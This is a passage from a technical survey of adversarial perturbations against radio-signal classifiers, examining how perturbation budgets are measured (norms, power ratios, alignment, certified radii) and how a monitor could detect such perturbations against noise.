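The cost of rotating a whole burst, given earlier for 10 degrees, follows from a general formula. If x + δ = e^{jθ}x, each sample moves along a chord of a circle, and the size of the change relative to the signal is

|e^{jθ} − 1| = 2 sin(θ/2).

For 30 degrees this is 0.518, and its square is 0.268, so the perturbation has 27% of the signal's power (−5.7 dB). That is 27 times the budget of the running example, but carrier recovery, the receiver's phase-correction stage, removes the perturbation completely.

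Other everyday changes also produce large perturbations. Raising the amplitude by 10% produces a perturbation with exactly 1% of the signal's power, which uses the whole budget, though automatic gain control undoes the change. Delaying the burst by one sample, an eighth of a symbol, produces a perturbation with about 5% of the signal's power for a root-raised-cosine signal with an excess bandwidth of 0.35, though timing recovery corrects the delay.

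Phase changes can harm a classifier even when every magnitude stays the same. Eilers and colleagues studied perturbations that change only the phase, by a different angle for each entry. Their version of the chord formula allows an entry of magnitude |x| to turn by up to 2 arcsin(ε/(2|x|)), so weak entries may turn further than strong ones. They tested two image classifiers on radar and prostate MRI data, each in a real-valued and a complex-valued version. Iterative phase-only attacks did more damage than iterative attacks that could change both phase and magnitude. On the radar data, the phase-only attacks reduced the classifiers' scores to zero at limits of 0.01 and above, while the unrestricted attacks never reduced them to zero.

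That result is odd, because every phase-only perturbation is also available to the unrestricted attack. Eilers and colleagues suggest that the restriction made the search easier, so the unrestricted results understate the worst case. The data also weren't communication signals. Still, a phase pattern that differs from sample to sample would survive carrier recovery, which removes only a common or slowly changing rotation.

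The complex-valued networks were more robust than the real-valued ones in most of these comparisons. The clearest exception was one architecture on the MRI data, where the real-valued version was much more robust until both versions were trained on perturbed examples (adversarial training). A particular complex-valued model therefore still needs to be tested for robustness.

A fixed norm can also misjudge harm because some signals tolerate less change than others. In *SafeAMC*, Maroto, Bovet and Frossard tested perturbations with one hundredth of the signal's power on RML2016.10a. They concluded that this was too strong for 16QAM and 64QAM because it could change the signal's true modulation. A classifier that answers "16QAM" is correct if the perturbation has turned a 64QAM signal into 16QAM.

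Moving every 64QAM point onto the nearest point of a suitably scaled 16QAM constellation takes about 4.8% of the signal's power. With 1% of the power, each point can move almost halfway. That wouldn't turn a long, clean 64QAM signal into 16QAM, but it may be enough in a noisy burst of 16 symbols, where the two schemes are hard to tell apart anyway. Maroto and colleagues propose a separate limit for each modulation, which would keep such cases from being counted as errors.

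### Measuring distance after alignment

One way to stop penalizing harmless changes is to undo them before measuring. Let y = x + δ be the perturbed signal. Multiplying y by a complex number c changes its gain and phase together, so the aligned distance is the smallest value of ‖x − cy‖₂ / ‖x‖₂ over all c. The best c has a closed form, and substituting it gives

D² = 1 − |ρ|², where ρ = Σ x[n] y*[n] / (‖x‖₂ ‖y‖₂).

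Here y* is the complex conjugate of y, and ρ is the correlation between the two signals. To correct timing as well, one shifts y by a range of delays and keeps the largest |ρ|.

A 30-degree rotation of the whole burst has |ρ| = 1, so D = 0. A perturbation that is uncorrelated with the signal and has 1% of its power gives D² = 0.0099, almost the same as before alignment. Rotating alternate samples by +5.7 and −5.7 degrees gives a plain distance of 1% of the signal's power, the same as rotating them all by 5.7 degrees in one direction. The aligned distance stays at 1% for the alternating rotation but drops to zero for the common one. This matches the behavior of carrier recovery, which can remove the common rotation but not the alternating one.

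Radio perturbation budgets usually limit δ itself, without aligning the signals first, as in Sadeghi and Larsson, Flowers and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, and Saini and colleagues. Eilers and colleagues separate phase from magnitude, but entry by entry, so their measure still counts a rotation shared by all entries as a change. In other settings, communication engineers normally align signals by correcting phase, gain and timing before they measure how far received symbols lie from their ideal positions.

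One practical reason to keep the plain norm as the budget is that the set of signals within a given aligned distance has an awkward shape, which complicates both the search for a worst case and any proof that none exists. Alignment can also discard information the model uses. Ma and colleagues list carrier frequency offset among the hardware imperfections that distinguish one transmitter from another, so a distance computed after frequency correction would not measure changes to that part of the fingerprint. A modulation classifier that works on raw samples may not correct phase, and if a 30-degree rotation makes it fail, that is a real failure even though the intended receiver would not notice the rotation.

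Reporting both distances for each perturbation avoids these problems. A large gap between them means much of the budget went into changes a receiver routinely removes. The alignment should include only the corrections that the named observer applies, within the ranges it uses.

### Raw samples, spectrograms and resource grids

A norm measures the array that the researcher perturbs, which may not be the signal on the air. For raw I/Q samples the two are closely related, and ℓ2 measures received energy. *Adversarial Attack on DL-based Massive MIMO CSI Feedback* (2020) also chooses ℓ2 because the norm "is used to calculate signal power", but the attacked network compresses a description of the radio channel, and a change to that description has no transmit power.

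Spectrograms create a subtler mismatch. They usually record power or magnitude, and these don't add. If a signal and a perturbation contribute complex values s and p to one cell, the power in the cell is

|s + p|² = |s|² + |p|² + 2 Re(s p*).

The last term depends on the relative phase of s and p. When p has 1% of the power of s, the cell's power can change by −19% to +21%. A perturbation computed directly on the spectrogram image leaves out this term and may result in values that no signal can produce, such as negative power in an empty cell. When windows overlap by 50%, the spectrogram also has about twice as many complex values as the signal has samples, so most arrays of that size are not the spectrogram of any signal.

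*White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* computes its perturbations on spectrograms already processed to remove the channel's influence. At −40 dB, a ten-thousandth of the power, PGD made a convolutional network misidentify 94.6% of transmissions. That power ratio applies to the processed spectrogram, so it doesn't follow that a transmitter could do the same at −40 dB. Ma and colleagues, continuing this work, also add the perturbation to the pre-processed input in their digital attacks, which they present as a worst case.

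*Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (2025) avoids the mismatch. The detector reads spectrograms, but the researchers optimize the perturbation as I/Q samples, which a radio can transmit, and compute each spectrogram from the altered signal. They limit the perturbation's average power in those samples to a tenth of the signal's.

Many modern systems, including 5G, use orthogonal frequency-division multiplexing (OFDM), which divides the data among many narrow frequency bands called subcarriers. The receiver converts each block of samples into one complex number per subcarrier and arranges the results by time and frequency in a resource grid. With suitable scaling, this conversion preserves energy, so an ℓ2 limit on the grid is also an ℓ2 limit on the samples that went into it.

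A peak limit on the subcarrier grid does not carry over to the time samples. If all 128 subcarriers have equal values with aligned phases, they combine into a single spike in time with about 11 times (√128) the amplitude of each grid value. The peak limit should be set on the time samples, because amplifiers and converters operate on them.

Saini and colleagues apply their ℓ2 limit to their 3,584-value grid and let the perturbation change each value independently. A jammer with one antenna would control only 14 × 128 = 1,792 values, because its channel would determine how each one arrived at the two receiving antennas. The limit therefore allows perturbations with twice as many free values as such a jammer could control, even if it knew the channel.

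### ℓ2 against ℓ∞

The main reason to use ℓ2 is that it measures power, which engineers already use to describe signals, noise and transmitter limits. Sadeghi and Larsson call it "a natural choice" for this reason. *A Deep Ensemble-based Wireless Receiver Architecture* acknowledges that other norms would work but chooses ℓ2 for the same reason. The phase argument above is a second reason to use it.

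Xie, Tan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Low-Interception Waveform* that most earlier methods used ℓ∞ and therefore produced relatively large perturbations that might corrupt the message. Their own method looks for the smallest ℓ2 change that fools the classifier. It cut accuracy on the 24 modulations of RML2018.01A from 94% to almost zero using a perturbation with about 1% of the signal's power. They report that the best earlier waveform needed about a third of the signal's power (−5 dB) to do the same.

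That is a difference of 15 dB, and the norm can't easily explain all of it. At equal power, the ℓ2 ball contains the ℓ∞ box, whose corners touch the ball's surface, so an ideal ℓ2 attack is at least as strong as an ideal ℓ∞ attack. For a linear model with normally distributed weights, though, the ℓ2 advantage is only about 2 dB. Xie and colleagues also changed the search method. Theirs runs for 100 steps and adjusts the size of the perturbation for each signal, whereas a fixed ε sets the same limit for easy and hard cases. A fair test would keep the search, classifier and power the same and vary only the norm.

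Channel noise easily disrupted the smallest perturbation, so Xie and colleagues used fewer steps and multiplied the amplitude by ten. The version that worked under noise had about a tenth of the signal's power and left accuracy at roughly 15%.

Researchers still use the ℓ∞ norm for three reasons. Software libraries from image research include sign-based attacks, and Owfi and colleagues still include FGSM and an iterative variant with momentum in their tests. An ℓ∞ limit also rules out spikes, which an ℓ2 limit does not. Finally, the limit is easy to express relative to the signal. Maroto and colleagues set the size of their ℓ∞ attack from the signal's energy, arguing that this measures perceptibility better than a fixed ε. Adversarial training with this budget raised a ResNet classifier's accuracy under attack from 17.7% to 32.5%, but lowered its accuracy on clean signals from 60.8% to 36.1%.

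The formula 2ε² converts ε to power exactly for FGSM, because FGSM always ends at a corner of the box. An iterative method may stop inside the box, in which case 2ε² is only an upper limit and the researcher has to measure the power of the finished perturbation.

The norm also influences what kind of perturbation the search finds. In *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting* (2025), perturbations with an ℓ2 limit mostly affected high frequencies and those with an ℓ∞ limit mostly affected low ones, so the choice of norm can determine how much of the perturbation a filter removes.

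For most radio work, an ℓ2 budget with a separate limit on peak magnitude is the best default. The ℓ2 norm converts directly to power, and the peak limit bounds each sample, which is the useful part of ℓ∞. Neither measure changes with carrier phase. A test that uses ℓ∞ for comparison with older results should also report the ℓ2 norm of its perturbations.

### Certified radii

A failed attack doesn't prove that a model is robust, because a better attack might succeed. A certified radius is stronger evidence, since it comes with a proof that no perturbation smaller than that radius changes the model's output. Randomized smoothing, the most common certification technique, gives this radius in the ℓ2 norm, so it fits a radio power budget well.

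The method adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and takes the most frequent label. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each I and Q value, and p_A the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning label. *RRISE* (2026) restates the result that Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019. Whenever p_A is above one half, the label is safe within

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A),

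where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Since nobody knows p_A exactly, the method uses a lower confidence bound estimated from the copies. This takes a lot of computing: *RRISE* cites over 1,500 GPU-hours for 50,000 images, and trains a second network to predict the smoothed probabilities instead.

Certifying the running example, whose perturbation has a norm of 1.13, would be hard. If 99% of noisy copies receive the right label, σ must be 1.13/2.33 = 0.49, since Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33. That is a noise power of 0.47, nearly five times the noise already in the channel, and the classifier would have to label 99% of the copies correctly despite it.

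The certified perturbation power is Φ⁻¹(p_A)²/(2N) times the power of the added noise. At 99% consistency, this is about 2% for 128 samples and 0.3% for 1,024. The certified power falls as inputs get longer, unless the classifier becomes more consistent. This is consistent with Flowers and colleagues' finding that the same power ratio did more harm to longer inputs.

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Randomized Smoothing*, applied the method to RML2016.10a with 10,000 noisy copies per signal and 99.9% confidence. Those settings cap the radius at about 3.2σ, even if every copy receives the same label. They report that σ = 0.001 worked best, but they also call this value the noise variance. At the dataset's stored scale, where each example has a norm of 1, the largest possible radius is 0.0032 (about 50 dB below the signal) if 0.001 is the standard deviation, and 0.10 (20 dB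 below) if it is the variance. They mention radii of 0.01 and 0.02, which are possible only if 0.001 is the variance.

They also place a low-pass filter before the smoothing step and show that the radius becomes R/L, where L is the filter's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can increase the distance between two inputs. For a linear filter, this is its highest gain at any frequency. A filter that never amplifies has L of at most 1, so it doesn't shrink the radius. Such a filter extends the radius mainly if it makes the classifier more consistent on noisy copies. By the same rule, a stage that amplifies everything tenfold divides the radius measured before the amplifier by ten. A certificate therefore has to state where in the receiver it applies.

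Kim and colleagues use "certified" more loosely. They classified 20 noisy copies of each perturbed signal and tested whether the majority was statistically significant. In one example the vote was 14 to 6 and the classifier abstained. In another, all 20 copies received the correct label, and Kim and colleagues describe the defence as certified with 95% confidence. That confidence applies to the vote, and they state no radius. Twenty matching votes put p_A above 0.86, so the formula gives a radius of about 0.0011 for their σ of 0.001. At the stored scale, a perturbation of that size is nearly 60 dB below the signal.

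*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews network designs that limit the Lipschitz constant of every layer, so that a single pass provides a certificate without repeated sampling. If no class score can change by more than L times the size of the input change, and the winning class leads by M, then a perturbation smaller than M/(2L) cannot change the predicted class.

A robustness certificate covers only perturbations that are small in its norm, so it can exclude changes that a receiver would tolerate. A certified radius of one tenth of the signal's norm, which would cover the running example, guarantees the right label only for rotations of up to 5.7 degrees. The classifier could still fail on a signal rotated by 30 degrees, which an ordinary receiver would decode without trouble. An evaluation should therefore test rotations, gain changes and delays separately, over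 the ranges that the radio is likely to encounter.

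## Stating the budget as a power ratio

A norm measures a perturbation in the units of the array that holds it, and those units change whenever software rescales the signal. A power ratio compares the perturbation with the signal or the noise, so any scaling that affects both cancels out. Many radio papers therefore state the budget in decibels. But they don't all define the ratio the same way, so two budgets with the same number can differ by 10 dB or more.

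### PSR, PNR and Es/Ej

Let P_δ, P_s and P_n be the average powers of the perturbation, the clean signal and the noise. Sadeghi and Larsson introduced two ratios for radio perturbations, the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) and the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR):

PSR = P_δ / P_s and PNR = P_δ / P_n.

Since the SNR is P_s / P_n, multiplying it by the PSR cancels the signal power and leaves the PNR. In decibels the product becomes a sum:

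PNR [dB] = PSR [dB] + SNR [dB].

Flowers and colleagues use the inverse of the PSR and write it Es/Ej. Es is the signal's energy per symbol, and Ej is the perturbation's energy over the same period (j stands for jamming). Both energies cover the same samples, so Es/Ej in decibels is the PSR with its sign reversed.

The running example therefore has a PSR of −20 dB, an Es/Ej of 20 dB and a PNR of −10 dB.

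When a transmitter has a fixed power limit, the PSR shows how much power a perturbation takes from the message. If the perturbation and the signal are uncorrelated, the message loses about 1% of the power at a PSR of −20 dB and about 9% at −10 dB.

The PNR is more useful than the PSR for comparing a perturbation with the noise expected at a receiver, but converting it to a PSR requires the SNR. A PNR of −10 dB means a PSR of −20 dB when the SNR is 10 dB. When the SNR is −10 dB, the same PNR means that the perturbation is as strong as the signal.

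Published results use different ratios. *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices* (Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues, 2025) reports robustness by PNR. Its large classifier, trained on perturbed examples, was 86.3% accurate at a PNR of −30 dB and 63.1% at −10 dB. A compact version fell from 78.8% to 50.8% over the same range. Sadeghi and Larsson plotted results for perturbations tailored to each signal against PNR, and results for a single perturbation reused for all signals against PSR. The reused perturbation halved the classifier's accuracy at a PSR of −10 dB. Comparing it with the tailored ones requires converting one ratio to the other at the right SNR.

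### Converting a norm to a ratio

A perturbation δ of N complex samples has energy ‖δ‖₂² = N·P_δ, where the average power P_δ is the signal power multiplied by the PSR. Writing the PSR in decibels gives the ℓ2 limit in the table. The other two limits assume that every sample is perturbed by the maximum allowed amount.

| Norm | Limit for a chosen PSR | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | √(N · P_s · 10^(PSR/10)) | 1.13 |
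| ℓ∞ over magnitudes | √(P_s · 10^(PSR/10)) | 0.1 |
| ℓ∞ over I and Q values | √(P_s · 10^(PSR/10) / 2) | 0.0707 |

Saini and colleagues use the ℓ2 formula with an average signal power of 1, so their budget is ε² = N_c · 10^(PSR/10), where N_c is the number of complex values in the grid. For N_c = 3,584 and a PSR of −10 dB, ε is √358.4, or 18.9. This is much larger than the 1.13 of the running example because the perturbation is ten times as powerful relative to the signal and there are 28 times as many values.

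*Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025) studies models that take measurements of a Wi-Fi channel as input. It expresses the ℓ2 limit as a fraction of each input's own norm:

ε = 10^(−R/20) · ‖x‖₂,

where R is the signal-to-perturbation ratio in decibels. The exponent contains 20 because a norm is an amplitude, and power grows with its square. At R = 20 dB, ε is one tenth of the signal's norm. Using 10 by mistake would make it one hundredth, which is a PSR of −40 dB.

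Flowers and colleagues start from the ℓ∞ limit over I and Q values, but they scale the signal so that its average energy per symbol is 1. With sps samples per symbol, the average power per sample is then 1/sps. Substituting this for P_s, and −R for the PSR, gives

ε = √(10^(−R/10) / (2 · sps)),

where R is Es/Ej in decibels. At 8 samples per symbol, R = 10 dB gives ε = 0.079 and R = 55 dB gives ε = 0.00044. In their printed formula the exponent contains only E_j, but these two values, which they also report, confirm that the number to enter is the ratio Es/Ej.

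Two mistakes can distort the ratio when it is calculated from data. The first is averaging the squares of 256 real values for one power and the squares of 128 complex magnitudes for the other. The real-valued average is half the complex one, so mixing them causes a 3 dB error, while using the same average for both powers leaves the ratio correct. The second is inferring the perturbation's power from the rise in total power, which works only if the perturbation is uncorrelated with the signal. The 10% rise in amplitude discussed earlier has a PSR of −20 dB, but it increases the total power by 21%, which would imply a PSR of −6.8 dB. It is safer to compute the perturbation's power from δ itself.

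### Why ε needs a scale

Suppose a paper reports that every I and Q value changes by 0.0707. The perturbation's power is 0.01, but its PSR depends on how the researchers scaled the signal.

| Scaling of the signal | Average power per sample | PSR |
|---|---|---|
| Average sample power of 1 | 1 | −20 dB |
| Energy of 1 per symbol, at 8 samples per symbol | 0.125 | −11.0 dB |
| Energy of 1 over all 128 samples | 0.0078 | +1.1 dB |

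The running example uses the first scaling, Flowers and colleagues use the second, and O'Shea and West describe the third for RML2016.10a. The same ε can therefore produce a perturbation with a hundredth of the signal's power or one stronger than the signal.

The scale can even change within one experiment. Flowers and colleagues' classifier rescales each input to an average power of 1. This multiplies the signal's amplitude by about √8, so an ε of 0.079 becomes roughly 0.22, which is about 32 times the image perturbation of 0.007 in the panda example, instead of eleven times. The PSR stays at −10 dB.

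### The scale of RML2016.10a

O'Shea and West added the noise before they scaled each example, so the energy of 1 belongs to the signal and noise together.

Lin and colleagues give no power ratio or scale for their ε of 0.001, which they chose partly by eye. The earlier estimate of about 1/4,000 assumes that the stored example has unit energy. The perturbation's energy is then 128 × 2 × 0.001² = 0.000256, which is 35.9 dB below that of the stored example.

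The PSR relative to the clean signal is higher, because noise takes up part of the stored energy. For ε = 0.001, the ratios at four of the dataset's SNRs are:

| SNR | Signal's share of the energy | PSR | PNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 dB | 98.4% | −35.8 dB | −17.8 dB |
| 10 dB | 90.9% | −35.5 dB | −25.5 dB |
| −8 dB | 13.7% | −27.3 dB | −35.3 dB |
| −20 dB | 1.0% | −15.9 dB | −35.9 dB |

Lin and colleagues plot accuracy against SNR with ε held constant. The PSR then changes by 20 dB across the dataset's SNR range, so the curve mixes the effect of noise with that of the changing PSR.

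All these figures depend on the stored examples having unit energy, and there is some reason to check that they do. Lin and colleagues found a 50% fall in accuracy at this ε, which is a strong effect for a perturbation 36 dB below the signal. Flowers and colleagues trained a similar network on the same dataset. In their tests, a 16QAM example changed label only when Es/Ej fell below 30 dB, and a BPSK example only below 15 dB. Differences in the attacks and noise levels may explain the gap, but it could also arise if the stored examples don't have unit energy.

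For instance, a script might divide each example by the sum of its magnitudes instead of the square root of its energy. Each sample of a constant-amplitude signal would then have a magnitude of 1/128, and an ε of 0.001 would give a PSR of −14.8 dB. A reader can identify the normalization from a few stored examples, where typical magnitudes are near 0.088 for unit energy and near 0.008 if the magnitudes add up to 1.

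The SNR labels also need checking. The code that generated RML2016.10a uses 10^(−SNR/10) as the noise amplitude, although that expression gives the noise power. For a unit-power signal, a label of 10 dB then means an actual SNR of 20 dB, and a PNR calculated from the label would be 10 dB too low.

### Where published budgets differ

The simplest confusion is over the sign of the ratio in decibels. Ma and colleagues, like Sadeghi and Larsson, define the PSR as perturbation power over signal power. A weaker perturbation therefore has a lower PSR but a higher Es/Ej, so "above 15 dB" can describe a weak perturbation in one paper and a very strong one in another. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* uses the same PSR but calls its inverse "SNR", although the formula doesn't include thermal noise. Putting that SNR into the equation for PNR would give 0 dB for every perturbation.

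The abbreviation PNR can also be misleading. *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (2026) uses it for "peak noise ratio", which compares the power of the adversarial noise with that of the signal and is therefore a form of PSR. The comparison uses the transmitted features rather than the image they represent, because the attack acts on the features.

A ratio can also apply to each example or only on average. The peak noise ratio divides by an average over many inputs, whereas the Wi-Fi study sets ε from each input's own norm. Suppose two bursts have powers of 0.5 and 1.5, and both receive a perturbation of power 0.01. The PSR based on their average power is −20 dB, but the individual PSRs are −17.0 and −21.8 dB. In a burst of 16 random 16QAM symbols, the choice of symbols makes the power vary with a standard deviation of about 0.6 dB. Fading can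 change the power far more, and the weakest bursts may then account for most of the errors.

Recorded signals raise the question of whether "signal power" includes noise. In their transformer study, Zhang and colleagues correct for the noise already present in the data. If x is the noisy example, noise makes up 1/(SNR + 1) of its energy on average, so the ℓ2 limit for a chosen PNR is

ε = √(PNR · ‖x‖₂² / (SNR + 1)),

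with both ratios as plain numbers instead of decibels. In the running example, the signal and noise together have an energy of about 140.8. Dividing by 11 and multiplying by 0.1 gives 1.28, whose square root is the expected 1.13. Treating all the measured energy as signal would replace SNR + 1 with SNR. The resulting perturbation would be 0.4 dB too strong at an SNR of 10 dB, 3 dB too strong at 0 dB and 20 dB too strong at −20 dB. Saini and colleagues avoid the problem by explicitly excluding noise from their PSR.

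Even a single paper can be ambiguous about where the perturbation's power is measured. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Wireless Signal Classifiers using CDI-aware GANs*, Sinha and Soysal (2023) calculate PNR from the perturbation's received power, after it has passed through the attacker's channel. Their problem statement limits the received energy to p_max, but their training procedure applies the same limit before transmission. The two limits agree only if the channel leaves the perturbation's energy unchanged.

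Saini and colleagues set the transmitted signal's average power to 1 but add the perturbation at the receiver. If the channel weakens the signal by 10 dB during one block, a nominal PSR of −10 dB becomes 0 dB at the antennas.

Bandwidth affects the PNR in particular, because the equation PNR = PSR + SNR holds only when all the powers refer to the same band. Flowers and colleagues calculate a similar ratio, Ej/N0, by subtracting Es/Ej from Es/N0 in decibels, where N0 is the noise power per unit of bandwidth. In the running example, each symbol collects the energy of eight samples, so Es/N0 is 19 dB although the SNR over the sampled band is 10 dB. Ej/N0 is then −1 dB, which makes the perturbation look almost as strong as the noise, whereas the PNR of −10 dB makes it look a tenth as strong.

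Papers on receivers often give Eb/N0 instead, where Eb is the energy per information bit. Saini and colleagues use 5 dB. Each of their QPSK symbols carries two coded bits, and half of those are redundant, so a symbol carries one information bit. Ignoring overhead such as pilots, Es/N0 is therefore also 5 dB, and a PSR of −10 dB corresponds to a PNR of about −5 dB.

A budget is an upper limit, and the actual perturbation may be weaker. Sadeghi and Larsson search for the smallest perturbation of each signal that changes the label, so many of their perturbations may fall well below the limit. A graph of accuracy against the limit would differ from one against the measured power.

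### The same ratio with a longer input

Even a well-defined PSR does not determine the perturbation's total energy. At the same PSR and signal power, a 512-sample perturbation has four times the energy of a 128-sample one, a difference of 6 dB.

In the comparison described earlier, Flowers and colleagues tested 128-, 256- and 512-sample inputs at equal power ratios. They suspected that larger inputs might make a model more vulnerable because the image network in the panda example took at least 196,608 input values, while the radio network took only 256. They trained the three networks on synthetic BPSK, QPSK, 8PSK, 16QAM and 64QAM signals, with Es/N0 from 0 to 20 dB and frequency offsets of up to 1% of the sample rate, and added FGSM perturbations directly to each network's input.

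The 512-sample network lost its lead to the 256-sample network once Es/Ej dropped below 55 dB, long before the complete reversal at 15 dB. At 55 dB, the perturbation has only about 1/316,000 of the signal's power. Flowers and colleagues conclude that a designer has to weigh the better accuracy of a longer input against its greater exposure to attack.

Their explanation is that a longer window lets in more adversarial energy. This is incomplete, because the window also lets in proportionally more of the signal. In a linear model, the evidence for the correct class could grow as fast as the perturbation's effect, leaving robustness unchanged. The reversal suggests that in these networks the evidence grew more slowly than the perturbation's effect. The experiment covers one network design and a single-step attack, so other models may behave differently. A useful further test would lower the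 PSR by 6 dB for the 512-sample network, to keep the total adversarial energy constant, and compare the results with those at equal PSR.

### What a paper must state

The success rate reported with a budget also needs a definition. For untargeted attacks, Ma and colleagues count every perturbed signal that receives a wrong label, including those the classifier would have misclassified without the attack. Lin and colleagues divide the number of successful attacks by the number of signals classified correctly before the attack. If a classifier is 80% accurate on clean signals, a perturbation of zero would have a success rate of 20% by the first definition and 0% by the second.

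A complete budget can still be brief, as in this one for the running example: "The PSR is −20 dB and the PNR is −10 dB for each 128-sample burst at the model's input, over the full sampled band, with noise excluded from the signal power. The signal has 8 samples per symbol and an average power of 1, and ‖δ‖₂ = 1.13."

A paper must state:

- the formula for the ratio, including which power is on top
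- the norm, its limit ε and the scale of the signal when the limit applies
- whether the ratio holds for each example or on average, and whether it is a limit or a measured value
- whether the signal power includes noise
- where each power applies: at the transmitter, at the receiving antenna or at the model's input
- the SNR and the bandwidth used for each power
- the number of complex samples in the input and the number per symbol

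## Testing the perturbation against noise

Every receiver has to cope with noise, so noise is a natural reference for judging a perturbation. In 2018, Sadeghi and Larsson considered a perturbation "(quasi) imperceptible" if its PNR is at most 1 (0 dB), because it is then no stronger than the noise. The running example has a PNR of −10 dB, well below this limit. But the PNR doesn't account for how a monitor filters the samples or how many it collects, and either can expose a perturbation that the rule allows.

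### The noise-level rule

Sadeghi and Larsson tested a classifier called VT-CNN2 on the RML2016.10a dataset at three SNRs, using perturbations tailored to each signal. At all three, the classifier could get every signal wrong once the perturbation was about as strong as the noise. Perturbations at least ten times weaker than the noise still reduced accuracy considerably, so a perturbation that passes the rule can still do harm.

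The rule is simple to apply, and there is a good case for it as a test of concealment. Engineers design receivers to tolerate noise. Adding random noise at a PNR of −10 dB to the running example would lower the SNR only from 10 dB to 9.6 dB, and many links vary by more than that in ordinary use. Random noise of that strength would also do little damage. Sadeghi and Larsson found Gaussian jamming far less effective than a reusable perturbation of equal power. An operator who saw a slight rise in noise would therefore have no reason to expect the classifier to fail.

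The case is weaker at the limit itself, a PNR of 0 dB, where the perturbation doubles the total disturbance and lowers the SNR by 3 dB. An operator who tracks link quality might well notice that drop. The rule also does not depend on signal power, so at an SNR of −10 dB it allows a perturbation with ten times the signal's power.

The labelling error in RML2016.10a described earlier also casts doubt on the published ratios. At a labelled SNR of 10 dB, a perturbation with a nominal PNR of 0 dB could be ten times as strong as the noise.

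The rule is still in use. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025) repeat it in *Vision Transformer with Adversarial Indicator Token against Adversarial Attacks* as the radio equivalent of the limits that keep image perturbations imperceptible.

### The ratio changes with bandwidth

A PNR calculated from raw samples includes all the noise in the sampled band, even noise that the receiver later filters out. A matched filter removes most of that noise but keeps a perturbation shaped like the transmitted pulse.

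In the running example, the perturbation has an energy of 1.28 over the burst, or 0.08 for each of the 16 symbols. If the filter is scaled to have unit energy, the noise power at its output is still 0.1. The PNR of the symbols is therefore 0.08/0.1 = 0.8, or about −1 dB. This is the highest possible value, because the filter can't collect more energy than the perturbation has.

| Type of perturbation | PNR of the raw samples | PNR after the matched filter |
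|---|---|---|
| Shaped like the transmitted pulse | −10 dB | about −1 dB |
| White, like the noise | −10 dB | −10 dB |
| Entirely outside the signal's band | −10 dB | close to zero power |

A perturbation that just meets the rule at the raw samples can therefore be eight times as strong as the noise in the values the receiver uses to decode bits. The limit at the raw samples would have to be −9 dB to guarantee a PNR of at most 0 dB in those values.

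The sample rate can also change the result, even if the attack stays the same. Suppose a researcher records the same transmission at 16 samples per symbol instead of 8, with a front end twice as wide. The noise power doubles and the perturbation's power stays the same, so the PNR falls by 3 dB.

A narrower filter has the opposite effect. A monitor can subtract the signal and split the burst into 128 frequency bins. If the perturbation is a pure tone, all of its energy may fall into one bin, where it is 12.8 times as strong as the noise. The PNR in that bin is then 11 dB, compared with −10 dB over the whole band. A PNR should therefore refer to the bandwidth that the named observer uses.

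A paper that reports a perturbation-to-noise ratio should also specify which noise it counts. One of the two datasets that Zhang and colleagues use contains equal powers of Gaussian noise and impulsive noise, which comes in short, strong bursts. They divide the perturbation's power by that of the impulsive noise alone, which gives a ratio 3 dB higher than dividing by the total noise power.

### Adding up many samples

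A monitor can test many samples together for a perturbation, so it doesn't have to recognize one in any single sample. Suppose it has decoded the message, rebuilt the clean signal and subtracted it from the recording. The remaining samples contain either noise or noise plus a perturbation. An energy detector averages their squared magnitudes and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

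For N complex samples of Gaussian noise with power P_n, the average has a standard deviation of P_n/√N. A perturbation raises the expected average by P_δ. Measured in standard deviations, the shift is

P_δ / (P_n/√N) = √N · PNR,

with the PNR as a plain number. For the running example, the shift is 1.1 standard deviations over 128 samples and 11.3 over 12,800.

If the threshold lets 1% of clean bursts trigger an alarm, the detector catches only about 12% of perturbed bursts when it examines them one at a time. When it examines 100 bursts together, it almost never misses the perturbation. Those 100 bursts contain 12,800 samples, which a receiver taking a million samples per second collects in 13 milliseconds.

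At the rule's limit of 0 dB, a single 128-sample burst shifts the average by 11.3 standard deviations. The next table gives the number of samples the detector needs to keep false alarms and misses at 1% each.

| PNR | Complex samples needed | Bursts of 128 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | about 40 | less than 1 |
| −10 dB | about 2,400 | 19 |
| −20 dB | about 220,000 | 1,700 |
| −30 dB | about 22 million | 170,000 |

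Each 10 dB reduction in the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) multiplies the number of samples needed for detection by about 100. A weak perturbation can therefore stay hidden for a long time, but enough samples will reveal it if the noise power is known exactly and the perturbation is always present. If only one burst in 100 is perturbed, the average PNR over a long recording is 20 dB lower than in the perturbed bursts.

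Subtracting the signal reduces the variation in a burst's measured power from about 0.04, as calculated earlier, to about 0.009, because the noise no longer mixes with the signal. The subtraction has to be accurate, since an error of 10% in the rebuilt signal's amplitude leaves a residue with a power of 0.01, the same as the perturbation's.

Several perturbations can also add up at one receiver, so Jiang and colleagues limit the power that leaks from each attacker to receivers other than its target. Ten uncorrelated leaks at a PNR of −10 dB each would add up to 0 dB, although each one satisfies the rule. Their power control reduces only this leakage, by maximizing the ratio of the aimed perturbation to leakage plus noise. They rely on the design of the aimed perturbation to make it inconspicuous, but an energy detector would still measure its power.

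### A limit on any detector

A more sophisticated test might find a perturbation that the energy detector misses. If the perturbation looks like Gaussian noise to the monitor, though, there is a limit to how much better such a test can do. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) uses this limit to study hidden transmissions.

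Let α be the probability of a false alarm and β the probability of a miss. Guessing gives α + β = 1, and a perfect detector gives 0. The best possible test achieves

α + β = 1 − V.

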